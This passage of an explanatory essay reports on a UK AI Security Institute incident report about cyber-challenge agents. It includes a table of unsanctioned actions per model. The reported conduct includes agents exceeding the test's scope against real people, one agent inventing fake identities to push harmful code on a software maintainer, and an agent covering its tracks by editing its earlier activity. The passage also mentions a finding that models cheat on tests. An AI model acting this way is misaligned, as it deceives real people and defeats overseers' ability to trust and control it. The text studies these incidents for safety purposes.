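Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs.

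| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are a poor guide to how the models differ, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single connected series. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

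No agent lacked anything that another agent was using. The agent that left accounts behind also offered to work with others on the same challenge. As in the attack on Hugging Face, other agents could use what it had acquired without making it less useful to the agent that acquired it, at least until someone closed the accounts.

Chance played a clearer part here, because the agent couldn't know whether a person would agree until it had asked. If each approach had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, using four identities instead of one would raise the agent's chance of at least one success from 10 to 34 per cent. Extra identities gave the agent useful options because it could see a refusal before deciding what to do next. In practice, the approaches weren't independent, since a maintainer who has just rejected suspicious code is likely to look harder at the next request. When someone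 challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

The agents acted over about four days, but AISI's main explanation is that they were trying to complete the challenge, a goal that doesn't require any concern for what happens afterwards. AISI adds that the challenge was hard, the agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

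That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A more general willingness to cheat may have contributed. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* mentions an earlier AISI finding that every leading model tested for cheating did cheat. AISI also describes the evidence as mixed on how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that took the maintainer for part of the simulation would have had less reason to hold back.

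AISI says that the public can't use the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The runs therefore show what agents may do when access is open and safeguards are off, but not how often agents in ordinary use would do it.

In both cases, agents could share what they gained without losing it, so neither shows what they would do if they had to compete. Researchers could test this in a sealed environment by giving a hundred agents a common message board and varying how many of them may pass. Sharing a discovery would lower an agent's own chance of passing if only ten could pass, but not if everyone could. Agents that stopped sharing under the quota, or tried to make others fail, would be responding to rivalry, while any that kept sharing would show a habit of cooperation that doesn't depend on what they stand to gain.
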